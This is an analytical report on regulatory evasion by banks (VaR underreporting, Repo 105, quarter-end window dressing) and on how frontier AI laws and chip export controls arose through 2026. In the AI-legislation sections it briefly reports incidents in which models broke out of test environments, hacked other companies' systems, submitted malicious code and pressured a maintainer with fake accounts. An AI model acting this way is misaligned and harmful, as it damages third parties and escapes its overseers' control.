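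Turbulent markets explain part of that rise, since every bank was using data from calmer years. To separate the effect of turbulence from deliberate underreporting, Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and allowed for lasting differences between them. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, about twice the usual total. This comparison doesn't settle whether the underreporting was deliberate, because a bank that had just lost money might also have held the securities whose prices kept moving.

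They therefore used the threshold in the penalty for breaches. A bank with five or more breaches in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital multiplier, which rises from three to as much as four. A bank with four breaches has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, but after the fifth it is already under scrutiny. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Breaches can also cluster because a bad model keeps producing them until somebody fixes it, but that alone would not produce a sharp jump at five.

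### Balance sheets that shrink on the reporting date

If regulators or investors check a bank's size only on the last day of the quarter, the bank can shrink for that day. The usual tool is the repurchase agreement, or repo, in which a bank sells a bond for cash and promises to buy it back, often within days. A repo is in effect a short loan secured by the bond, and accountants normally record it as one.

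Lehman Brothers recorded some repos as sales. In a transaction it called Repo 105, it handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash. Lehman argued that the extra collateral allowed it to treat the bonds as sold. It used the cash to pay off other debts just before the quarter ended, which made both its assets and its debts look smaller. A few days later it borrowed again and bought the bonds back.

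| End of quarter | Repo 105 | Reported ratio of net assets to equity | Ratio without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Repo 105 cost more than an ordinary repo, which Lehman could usually have used to borrow against the same bonds. In April 2008 a senior executive called the practice "another drug we r on". No American law firm would confirm that the transactions counted as sales, so Lehman carried them out through its London subsidiary under an English legal opinion.

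Lehman was mainly trying to influence investors and rating agencies, and it hid the practice from them, so this case is closer to Kane's evasion than to his avoidance. Other banks have shrunk their balance sheets lawfully by actually borrowing less. Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, examined daily data on a $1.7 trillion part of the American repo market from 2008 to 2014. Non-American banks withdrew about $170 billion before the end of each quarter, and most of it came back soon afterwards. By comparison, the whole market fell by only $76 billion during the turmoil of 2008.

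Banks sold bonds issued by government-backed agencies in the last days of each quarter and bought them back in the first days of the next. Their quarterly retreat also left money-market funds with about $20 billion of cash that they could not invest at each quarter-end until September 2013, when the Federal Reserve began borrowing from the funds through a new programme. This became a substitute for lending to the banks that had pulled back.

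European data give the clearest evidence that reporting dates cause these movements. Bassi, Behn and colleagues, in *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, studied 36 large euro-area banks between 2016 and 2021. The banks cut their repos by about €66 billion at the end of an ordinary quarter and €132 billion at the end of the year. Two-week repos began to fall ten or eleven trading days before the reporting date, one-week repos five or six days before, and overnight repos only in the last two days. Banks were therefore avoiding exactly the loans that would still be outstanding on the reporting date. Interest rates on repos also fell, whereas a shortage of cash among lenders should have raised them.

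### Staying below a size threshold

A bank can also avoid a rule by staying small enough for the rule not to apply. Dodd-Frank set thresholds at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets, and laws on frontier AI use thresholds too. Crossing $10 billion brought supervision by the new consumer bureau, yearly stress tests run by the bank itself, and a limit on the fees it could collect from shops when customers paid by debit card. The average fee had been about 44 cents. The limit for a $40 purchase was about 24 cents, so a bank with 100 million purchases a year would lose:

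100 million × $0.20 = $20 million a year

The bank would take on that whole cost as soon as it crossed $10 billion. If every extra $1 billion of assets earned it $10 million a year, it would need to grow to about $12 billion before crossing paid off. Many banks that would otherwise have between $10 billion and $12 billion should therefore stop just short of $10 billion. Researchers can estimate what bankers believe a rule costs them from the number of banks missing above a threshold and the surplus below it.

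*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) found that banks bunched below Dodd-Frank's size thresholds, and used this to estimate what the rules cost them. The implied costs were substantial but much lower than banks' own estimates. This evidence is useful because banks give up profit when they turn down growth to stay below a threshold, whereas they lose nothing by exaggerating costs in a survey. The method works less well at the $50 billion threshold because few American banks are near that size.

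New York Community Bancorp was one of those few. It kept its assets just under the $50 billion threshold for years, and grew quickly after Congress raised the threshold in 2018. Purchases of other banks took it past $100 billion in 2023, where stricter standards applied. In January 2024 it cut its dividend by 70%, partly to build up the capital it now needed, and announced heavy losses on property loans. Its shares collapsed, and investors put in about $1 billion that March. The bad loans were the deeper problem, but the stricter standards made the bank deal with them sooner.

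Bunching sometimes serves the rule's purpose. Congress set the $50 billion threshold because the collapse of a large bank does more damage, and a bank that stays smaller all year is less dangerous in that respect. The debit-card limit has no such purpose, so a bank that turns away business to avoid it doesn't make anyone safer. Whether that limit applies also depends on a bank's assets at the end of the calendar year, so a bank slightly above $10 billion has a reason to shrink for a few days in December.

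### The leverage ratio

Basel III's leverage ratio guards against unreliable risk weights by requiring capital of at least 3% of a bank's total assets and similar commitments, however safe the bank's models rate them. A bank that held only the safest group of German loans would have needed 1.9 of capital per 100 of loans under its own estimates. The leverage ratio would have raised this to 3, about half of the 6.1 that actual defaults implied.

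Like Basel I's broad categories, a leverage ratio requires the same capital for assets of different risk, so it makes safe assets less attractive to a bank that it constrains. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2017) tested this effect on banks in the European Union in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*. They found that banks with little capital took somewhat more risk in response to the coming requirement, but that the added capital outweighed this and made them less likely to get into serious trouble.

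The leverage ratio rule also gave banks a new reason to shrink at quarter-end. A repo adds to total assets but barely affects risk-weighted assets, because the cash has a risk weight of zero. Bassi and colleagues found that the banks with the lowest leverage ratios cut their repos most, while differences in risk-weighted capital had no effect. The surcharge for the world's largest banks, which depends on year-end figures, added to the effect in December.

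### A floor under the models

Under the 2017 Basel agreement, the risk weight still depends on the bank's estimate of default, as the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* sets out, but an "output floor" stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard risk weights would give. For corporate loans with a standard weight of 100%, that means at least 5.8 of capital per 100:

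| Estimated yearly default chance | Capital from the model | Capital if the floor applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 0.5% | 5.57 | 5.80 |
| 0.05% | 1.57 | 5.80 |

On these figures, the floor would have almost closed the gap for the German loans that banks rated safest. But it applies to the bank as a whole, so a bank can still use very low estimates for some loans if its models give high enough weights to others. The European Union introduced the floor at 50% in 2025 and will raise it in stages to 72.5% in 2030, and the United States has not adopted it yet, so the case for it still rests more on calculations like these than on observed results.

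The floor also weakens the incentive for safe lending that Basel II's models were meant to provide. A bank bound by the floor saves no capital by lending to a company with a 0.05% chance of default instead of one with a 0.5% chance.

### Averages instead of a single day

A bank gains almost nothing by briefly cutting its assets at the end of a quarter if the rule measures its average assets over the quarter. Suppose a bank has 1,000 of assets and cuts them to 900 for five of the quarter's 63 trading days, including the last. It has 900 of assets on the last day, but its average for the quarter is 992.

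Munyan's data are good evidence that averaging works. American banks had to report quarterly averages as well as quarter-end figures, and they did not shrink noticeably in the market where foreign banks withdrew $170 billion. Munyan acknowledges that regulation of the two groups also differed in other ways, so averaging may not explain the whole contrast. Foreign banks continued to withdraw at quarter-end after the study. BloombergQuint's *European Banks Exploit a Weakness to Cut $145 Billion in Trades* describes euro-area and Swiss banks still doing so after they had begun to disclose their leverage ratios.

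The Basel Committee warned banks about window dressing in October 2018, according to The DESK's *BIS targets liquidity cliff in repo*, and the next year it recommended quarterly averages for disclosing the leverage ratio. It later found that window dressing accounted for about half of the year-end contractions it observed at the largest banks (FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*). Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* reports that the committee also proposed averaging the figures used to set these banks' surcharge, preferably using daily values.

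Daily averages would give banks less reason to withdraw from the repo market in December. But a bank that wanted a lower surcharge would then have to be smaller all year, and *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price* raises the possibility that it might lend less in every month. Regulators may welcome this, since a bank that stays smaller reduces its risk as well as the measure used to set its surcharge.

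### Supervisors' judgement

Supervisors can also inspect the models and reject bad ones, but this is hard, and they had approved every model in the German study. A large bank may have more than a hundred models with thousands of parameters. Defaults among safe companies are so rare that it takes years to prove an estimate wrong, and German supervisors did not see the interest rates that revealed what the banks were doing.

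A more intensive review by the European Central Bank had clearer results. It began in 2017 and involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff, as Behn and colleagues describe. By 2021 it had raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, equal to roughly €22 billion of capital at an 8% capital requirement. The review corrected estimates that an automatic rule had accepted, but it took four years, and banks can change their lending again once the examiners leave.

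Automatic penalties are quicker, but they can come when new capital is expensive to raise. After volatile markets in the spring of 2025, the Federal Reserve made JPMorgan Chase hold billions of dollars more against its trading because its losses had exceeded its model's limits too often (Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*). JPMorgan could afford this, but a weaker bank might prefer to underreport its risk during a crisis and accept a possible penalty later, when capital would be cheaper. Begley and colleagues found that underreporting was worst when the whole financial system was under stress.

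Better measurement does not necessarily help. Sizova found that after the United States changed its rules to capture trading risk more fully, banks reported less risk and exceeded their reported limits more often.

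## What has prompted the AI rules made so far

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed binding rules for frontier AI without waiting for an AI disaster. Their legislators acted on forecasts that a model might help someone build a biological weapon, attack a power grid or escape its developers' control. The clearest case of an AI rule that followed harm is the EU's 2026 ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, but that ban is not mainly about frontier models.

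The table sorts these rules, and some that failed or are still pending, by trigger and strength. The trigger is the reason legislators gave in the law's text, its preamble or their own statements. For strength, each row gives the strongest power in the rule. Disclosure rules require companies to publish or report what they are doing about a danger, audit rules require them to let outsiders check, and the strictest rules let a government keep a model off the market.

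| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Strongest power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Forecast | Disclosure to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models, 2024 | Forecast | Withdrawal of a model | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, 2024 | Mostly forecast | Checks before sale | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
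| California SB 1047, 2024 | Forecast | Ban on releasing dangerous models | Vetoed |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Forecast | Disclosure | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Forecast | Disclosure | Starts in January 2027 |
| EU nudification ban, 2026 | Harm done | Ban on sale and use | In force since December 2, 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Forecast | Audit | Starts in January 2027, audits from 2028 |
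| Great American AI Act draft and FRONTIER Act, June and July 2026 | Forecast | Audit | Not enacted |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Forecast and near misses | Blocking a release | Not enacted |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Near misses | Emergency power to stop a model | Outline only |

Legislators write a preamble to justify a law, so it may leave out what really prompted them. Dates are better evidence, because an incident cannot have prompted someone to write a bill that already existed, although it may explain why the bill passed.

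### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

The European Commission promised a law on AI in 2019 and proposed one in April 2021. The proposal dealt mainly with "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device. Some of the harm it addressed had already happened. In the Netherlands, the tax authority had used a risk-scoring algorithm while wrongly accusing thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. But the Commission had promised the law before then and was concerned with a much wider range of AI uses.

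The 2021 proposal barely mentioned general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and legislators spent much of the next year arguing about how to regulate the models behind it. France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead of binding duties. The compromise of December 2023 placed the strictest duties on companies that provide models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. The companies must test these models for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The preamble lists examples of the risks, including major accidents, easier access to chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control, but it doesn't cite any incident.

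These duties have applied since August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. Companies don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so it can use these powers only after release. Even so, the duties are the best single piece of evidence against the claim that serious rules come only after disasters, because they are binding and backed by large penalties.

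ChatGPT was a focusing event, since it put general-purpose models at the top of the agenda within weeks. A defender of the claim that rules only follow disasters could argue that it forced legislators to act, but it had done no large, widely recognised harm. The episode suggests that a popular product can create some of the political pressure that people usually expect from a catastrophe.

### The European amendment of July 2026

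In July 2026, two years after adopting the AI Act, the EU amended it through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment postponed forward-looking duties and banned a practice that had already hurt people. The two changes had different origins.

The Commission proposed the delay on November 19, 2025 (Niestadt, 2026, *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*). The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems to meet their duties moved back 16 months, from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The deadline for systems built into other products moved back one year, to August 2, 2028. The reason given in the preamble is that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

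That reason is plausible, because a company can't easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard, but it was not the only motive. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the amendment through Parliament, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The other, Michael McNamara, said the aim was legal certainty. No disaster had given legislators a reason to hurry, and they lost little by delaying. The amendment did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

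The Commission's proposal contained no ban on nudification apps. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok, and users of the social network X began making sexualised pictures of real women and girls. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, estimated that users made at least 6,700 such images between January 5 and 6 (The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*). The Record put the eventual total in the millions.

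On March 11, 2026, the Commission confirmed that existing EU law did not ban AI systems that can make such images. France and Spain were already campaigning for a ban, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole amendment unless it included one. National governments added the ban to their position that week, and two parliamentary committees backed a similar one on March 18. McNamara called the ban "something that our citizens expect" in the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The final vote in June was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

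The sequence strongly suggests that the Grok scandal caused the ban. The ban was absent from the text in November but present in March, and The Next Web reports that negotiators never meant to include it. The law was signed about six months after the scandal, whereas the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. The ban was faster partly for reasons unrelated to public anger, since it covers one practice and was added to a bill already in progress.

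But the harm began years before the scandal. In 2019 an app called DeepNude offered to turn photographs of women into fake nudes, and in 2023 boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used a similar tool on photographs of about twenty girls. In 2024 the EU told member states to make sharing such images a crime by 2027. Grok added scale, worldwide publicity and a famous company to blame. The AI Act had also given the Commission a way to act sooner, by requiring a regular review of which practices to ban. The Commission missed the review's August 2025 deadline, which fell four months before the scandal.

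The ban covers systems meant for making these images, as well as systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lack adequate safeguards. Companies may still develop the underlying capability. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Legislators had set that maximum for every banned practice in 2024, so it doesn't show that rules made after harm are heavier. They had also banned social scoring, the ranking of people by their behaviour, which was more a fear than a common practice in Europe. The scandal led them to move nudification into the strictest category of an existing law.

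The EU's ban on AI nudification took effect on December 2. The next day, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible there. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but regulators evidently have no easy way to act against websites that ignore them, even when the public is outraged.

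### From California's veto to Illinois's audits

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strong AI safety bill based on forecasts of harm, and a year later he signed a weaker one. The first bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. In the bill's findings, the legislature warned about what future AI might do, such as helping people make biological or nuclear weapons.

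Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but objected that the bill singled out the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. He asked a group of experts to study the matter. One year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It does not include an audit requirement, a shutdown requirement or a ban on releasing dangerous models. Its findings again cite possible hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but no past accident.

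New York's RAISE Act lost its strongest parts in much the same way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. From January 1, 2027, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act*, published in November 2026 by The Paypers, a trade publication. An office within the state's financial regulator oversees these developers.

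In both states, forecasts were enough to pass a disclosure law but not to create a power to stop a release. Heavy opposition from AI companies may explain this. Legislators may also have been unsure which risks were real, which is a reasonable ground for demanding information first. We can't tell whether a catastrophe would have changed either governor's mind, but these cases fit the claim that rules are heavier after disasters better than the claim that rules come only after disasters.

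Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's July 2026 note *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law does not seem to have been a response to OpenAI's disclosure that its models had hacked Hugging Face, although the governor signed it in the same month, July 2026. On June 4, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that sponsors of a federal bill already listed Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws. Illinois seems to have built on California's and New York's laws, much as new rules in Hail and colleagues' study tended to follow other recent rules.

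Whether these laws count as "serious" depends partly on what a violation could cost. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fines would be:

- California's SB 53: $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of revenue
- EU duties for general-purpose models: 3% × $10 billion = $300 million
- EU nudification ban: 7% × $10 billion = $700 million

California's fine is arguably too small to matter to such a company. That objection doesn't apply to the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which were also prompted by a forecast.

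### Federal bills before and after the summer of 2026

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed the first binding federal duty on frontier AI. It required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their safety tests to the government. The order was based on forecasts of harm. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

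In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Two days later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call, the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

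The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, a provision that safety groups strongly opposed. Obernolte said the draft was a response to the rapid advance of a critical technology. Trahan spoke of threats that were already "here and growing by the day", without naming an incident. Another House bill, proposed on June 25, would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026)). All of this came before OpenAI's disclosure in July.

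Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Although this was the same month as the hack, the bill was not a reaction to it, since they had drawn it from the broader June draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill would apply to models above 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that officials could adjust, and would require the largest developers to hire federally licensed auditors (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). In his statement, Obernolte again stressed fast progress and catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

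The first clear reaction came in August, when Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat who had helped to release the June draft, wanted to add language on how companies must contain their models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On September 16, ten House members, three of them Republicans, wrote to their leaders asking them to act on "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur". They pointed out that committees had already approved dozens of AI bills with support from both parties (letter quoted in Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). This is close to the pattern Kingdon described, in which an event gives advocates an opening for proposals they already have.

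Safety groups used the same opportunity. In a letter to the Senate that day, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies argued for mandatory standards and independent audits, citing the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts. ARI was already campaigning on federal AI legislation in June, and the hack gave it a new argument.

The Senate proposal of September went furthest. It would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm (a "duty of care") and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge that decision in federal court. No text was public in mid-September, and these terms come from unnamed aides and lobbyists (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs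 the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

The trigger is hard to identify, and forecasts from insiders may have mattered as much as the near misses. The hack was two months old. In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, saying that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Days later the heads of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development, and AI shares fell worldwide, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Cruz said he was working on biological and nuclear threats, neither of which has produced an AI disaster.

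The talks had stopped by September 29. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that without an agreement, any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Trump had said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign a new law.

The election gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, but that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. If it does, an election mostly about other issues will have made new AI rules possible, as the election of 1912 did for the Federal Reserve. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, it will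 lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

On November 19, after the vote, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, which would give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger and leave states free to adopt stricter rules. Representative Sara Jacobs justified it by saying that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The same day, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, started an AI safety caucus. Its founders cited the Hugging Face breach and a later warning from Anthropic that its models had also broken out of tests and got into other organisations' systems (Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI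 safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

The federal proposals became stricter after July, moving from publication and audits to a power to stop models. This is some evidence that near misses lead to stricter proposals, but it is weaker because models were becoming more capable throughout, and California's legislature had already passed a ban on dangerous releases in 2024. So far the incidents have won supporters for federal rules but have not produced a federal law. Reformers have still done better than they did after the near collapse of LTCM in 1998, when Congress stopped regulators from writing new rules on derivatives.

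### Official responses that needed no new law

The other incidents of 2026 brought investigations and warnings. In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models. The model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm, so this was a near miss. It investigated and published its findings in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The findings may improve later tests, but they place no duty on any company.

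The autumn attacks did cause harm. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The FBI also issued a warning on December 5. The British agency thought ordinary good security would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, which gives legislators a reason to leave AI developers alone. Attackers also relied on cheap open models and on access that others had resold illegally. A rule for the few largest developers might therefore do little to prevent such attacks, even if the attacks helped get it passed.

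The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has done the most with its existing powers. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The inquiry had begun in the summer. The near misses probably influenced it, given the reported request for documents on safety incidents, but the commission also asked about privacy policies, and nobody outside it knows what started the inquiry. Anthropic said the inquiry could change how the company designs its models.

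The commission has a weaker basis for making an early rule than Spain's central bank had in 2000. The commission can punish a company that misleads customers about safety, but it has no general power to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. An inquiry, unlike a rule, also binds only the companies involved.

### What a record without a disaster can show

No frontier model has yet caused the kind of disaster these laws are meant to prevent, so every frontier rule so far is necessarily anticipatory, just as every banking law would be in a country that had never had a banking crisis. The EU's duties for general-purpose models are enough to refute the claim that rules come only after disasters, and the state laws are weaker counterexamples.

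We can't tell from the record whether rules are more likely after a disaster. Romano could compare crisis periods with calm years, but frontier AI has had only calm years. The nudification ban is the closest thing to a test. Legislators mostly left the apps alone for years, then acted quickly and by a large majority once the harm was widely known. But it is one case, and image abuse has identifiable victims and few defenders. A costly rule on the largest AI companies would divide legislators much more.

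Early counts may also overstate the influence of forecasts, because adopted rules can still be cancelled, delayed or overridden. Trump cancelled Biden's reporting duty after 15 months, and the EU delayed its high-risk duties before most of them had applied to anyone. The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect yet, and Congress could still override them, as both the June draft and the Senate proposal would have done in part. If Congress replaced them with a weaker federal standard, someone counting in 2030 might find that few of the rules based on forecasts had lasted long enough to matter.

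Governments have been writing rules for frontier AI only since about 2023, whereas banking regulators had powers, staff and decades of practice before most of the crises in Romano's count. Legislators in a new field often start with disclosure because they don't yet know what else to require, so starting there doesn't show that stricter rules need a disaster. Illinois has already moved from disclosure to audits without one.

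## How AI and chip companies have responded to rules

Laws on frontier AI are too new for studies like those of the banks, but companies have already responded to rules on AI and on the chips that run it. Some have complied, while others have redesigned a product so that a rule no longer applies, broken the rule, or lobbied to change it. The fullest record comes from American export controls on AI chips, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has run since October 2022. They are meant to keep China from using advanced AI for weapons and surveillance, not to make AI models safe. But like many AI laws, they set technical limits on a fast-moving industry, and officials adopted them because of a forecast.

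### Chips redesigned to fit the limits

Companies train large models on thousands of chips at once, so it matters how fast each chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with the others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to sell China any chip that reached certain limits on both, and officials would normally refuse one. The limit on connection speed was 600 gigabytes a second, as the law firm summary Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) sets out. The limit on calculation was a score of 4,800. To get the score, BIS multiplied the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. For Nvidia's A100, that gave:

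312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100's connection speed was exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it reached both limits. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculates just as fast but exchanges data at only 400 gigabytes a second, according to Nvidia's datasheet. In August 2022, before the general rule, the government had already required Nvidia, with immediate effect, to get a licence to sell China the A100 or its more powerful successor, the H100. *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, published by AI Business, reports that the A800 went into production in the third quarter. Nvidia then slowed the H100's connections in the same way and sold the result as the H800.

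A year later BIS tightened the rule. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that officials had learned some unrestricted chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. The revision removed the connection-speed test, as Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* notes, so a score of 4,800 was now enough to restrict a chip. It also added a limit on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without that limit, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several small ones of the same total power.

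Nvidia announced another chip for China, the H20, within weeks:

- Score: 148 × 16 = 2,368
- Density: 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

For a chip of that density, restrictions began at a score of 2,400.

| Chip | Score | Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | Restricted under the 2022 rule | Restricted under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
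| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No |

The H20 kept the H100's full connection speed, which the rule no longer limited, and had faster memory than the original H100. This made it good at running already-trained models. But it had only 15% of the H100's processing score, whereas the A800 had kept all of the A100's. Chinese customers therefore lost much more processing power under the revised rule than under the first one, even though Nvidia found a way to keep selling to them.

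The gap in the first rule lasted a year, and the one that allowed the H20 lasted about 17 months, until the government required a licence for that chip in April 2025. Both delays fit Kane's expectation that firms adapt faster than governments can write the next rule. The first gap allowed the H800, which DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used for one of its language models, according to Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Nvidia's rival AMD also designed chips to fall just below the limits, and Changxin Memory Technologies, a Chinese manufacturer, reportedly recalculated the features of its chips to fit under them.

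Nvidia complied with the 2025 licence requirement, writing off about $4.5 billion of H20 inventory and orders. It also began work on two more chips for China. In August 2025 BIS approved H20 sales on condition that the US government received 15% of the proceeds.

### Lobbying for a looser limit

The next change went further in Nvidia's favour. Nvidia had altered its chips to fit the rule in 2022 and 2023, but this time the government relaxed the rule to accommodate an existing chip. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, which has nearly seven times the H20's score. In January 2026 BIS replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a score below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The H200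 scores 15,832 and is eligible for this review.

The easing followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It also followed a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, so we can't tell how much the lobbying contributed.

The government charges a 25% tariff on these chips when they pass through the United States for testing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), it is unclear whether this is legal, because Congress has banned fees for export licences and the Constitution bans taxes on exports. But the companies that pay the tariff have little reason to sue, because they could lose their licences if they won.

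Permission did not immediately lead to sales. A Commerce Department official told Congress in late February that Nvidia had not yet sold China a single H200 (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). Sales of licensed chips from the H200's product family reached $2.4 billion in the quarter ended October 25. In November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them and had left them out of its forecast (Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026)). Beijing had been restricting imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for its approval. By then Chinese policy may have been limiting sales more than American rules were.

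### Foreign subsidiaries, rented chips and smuggling

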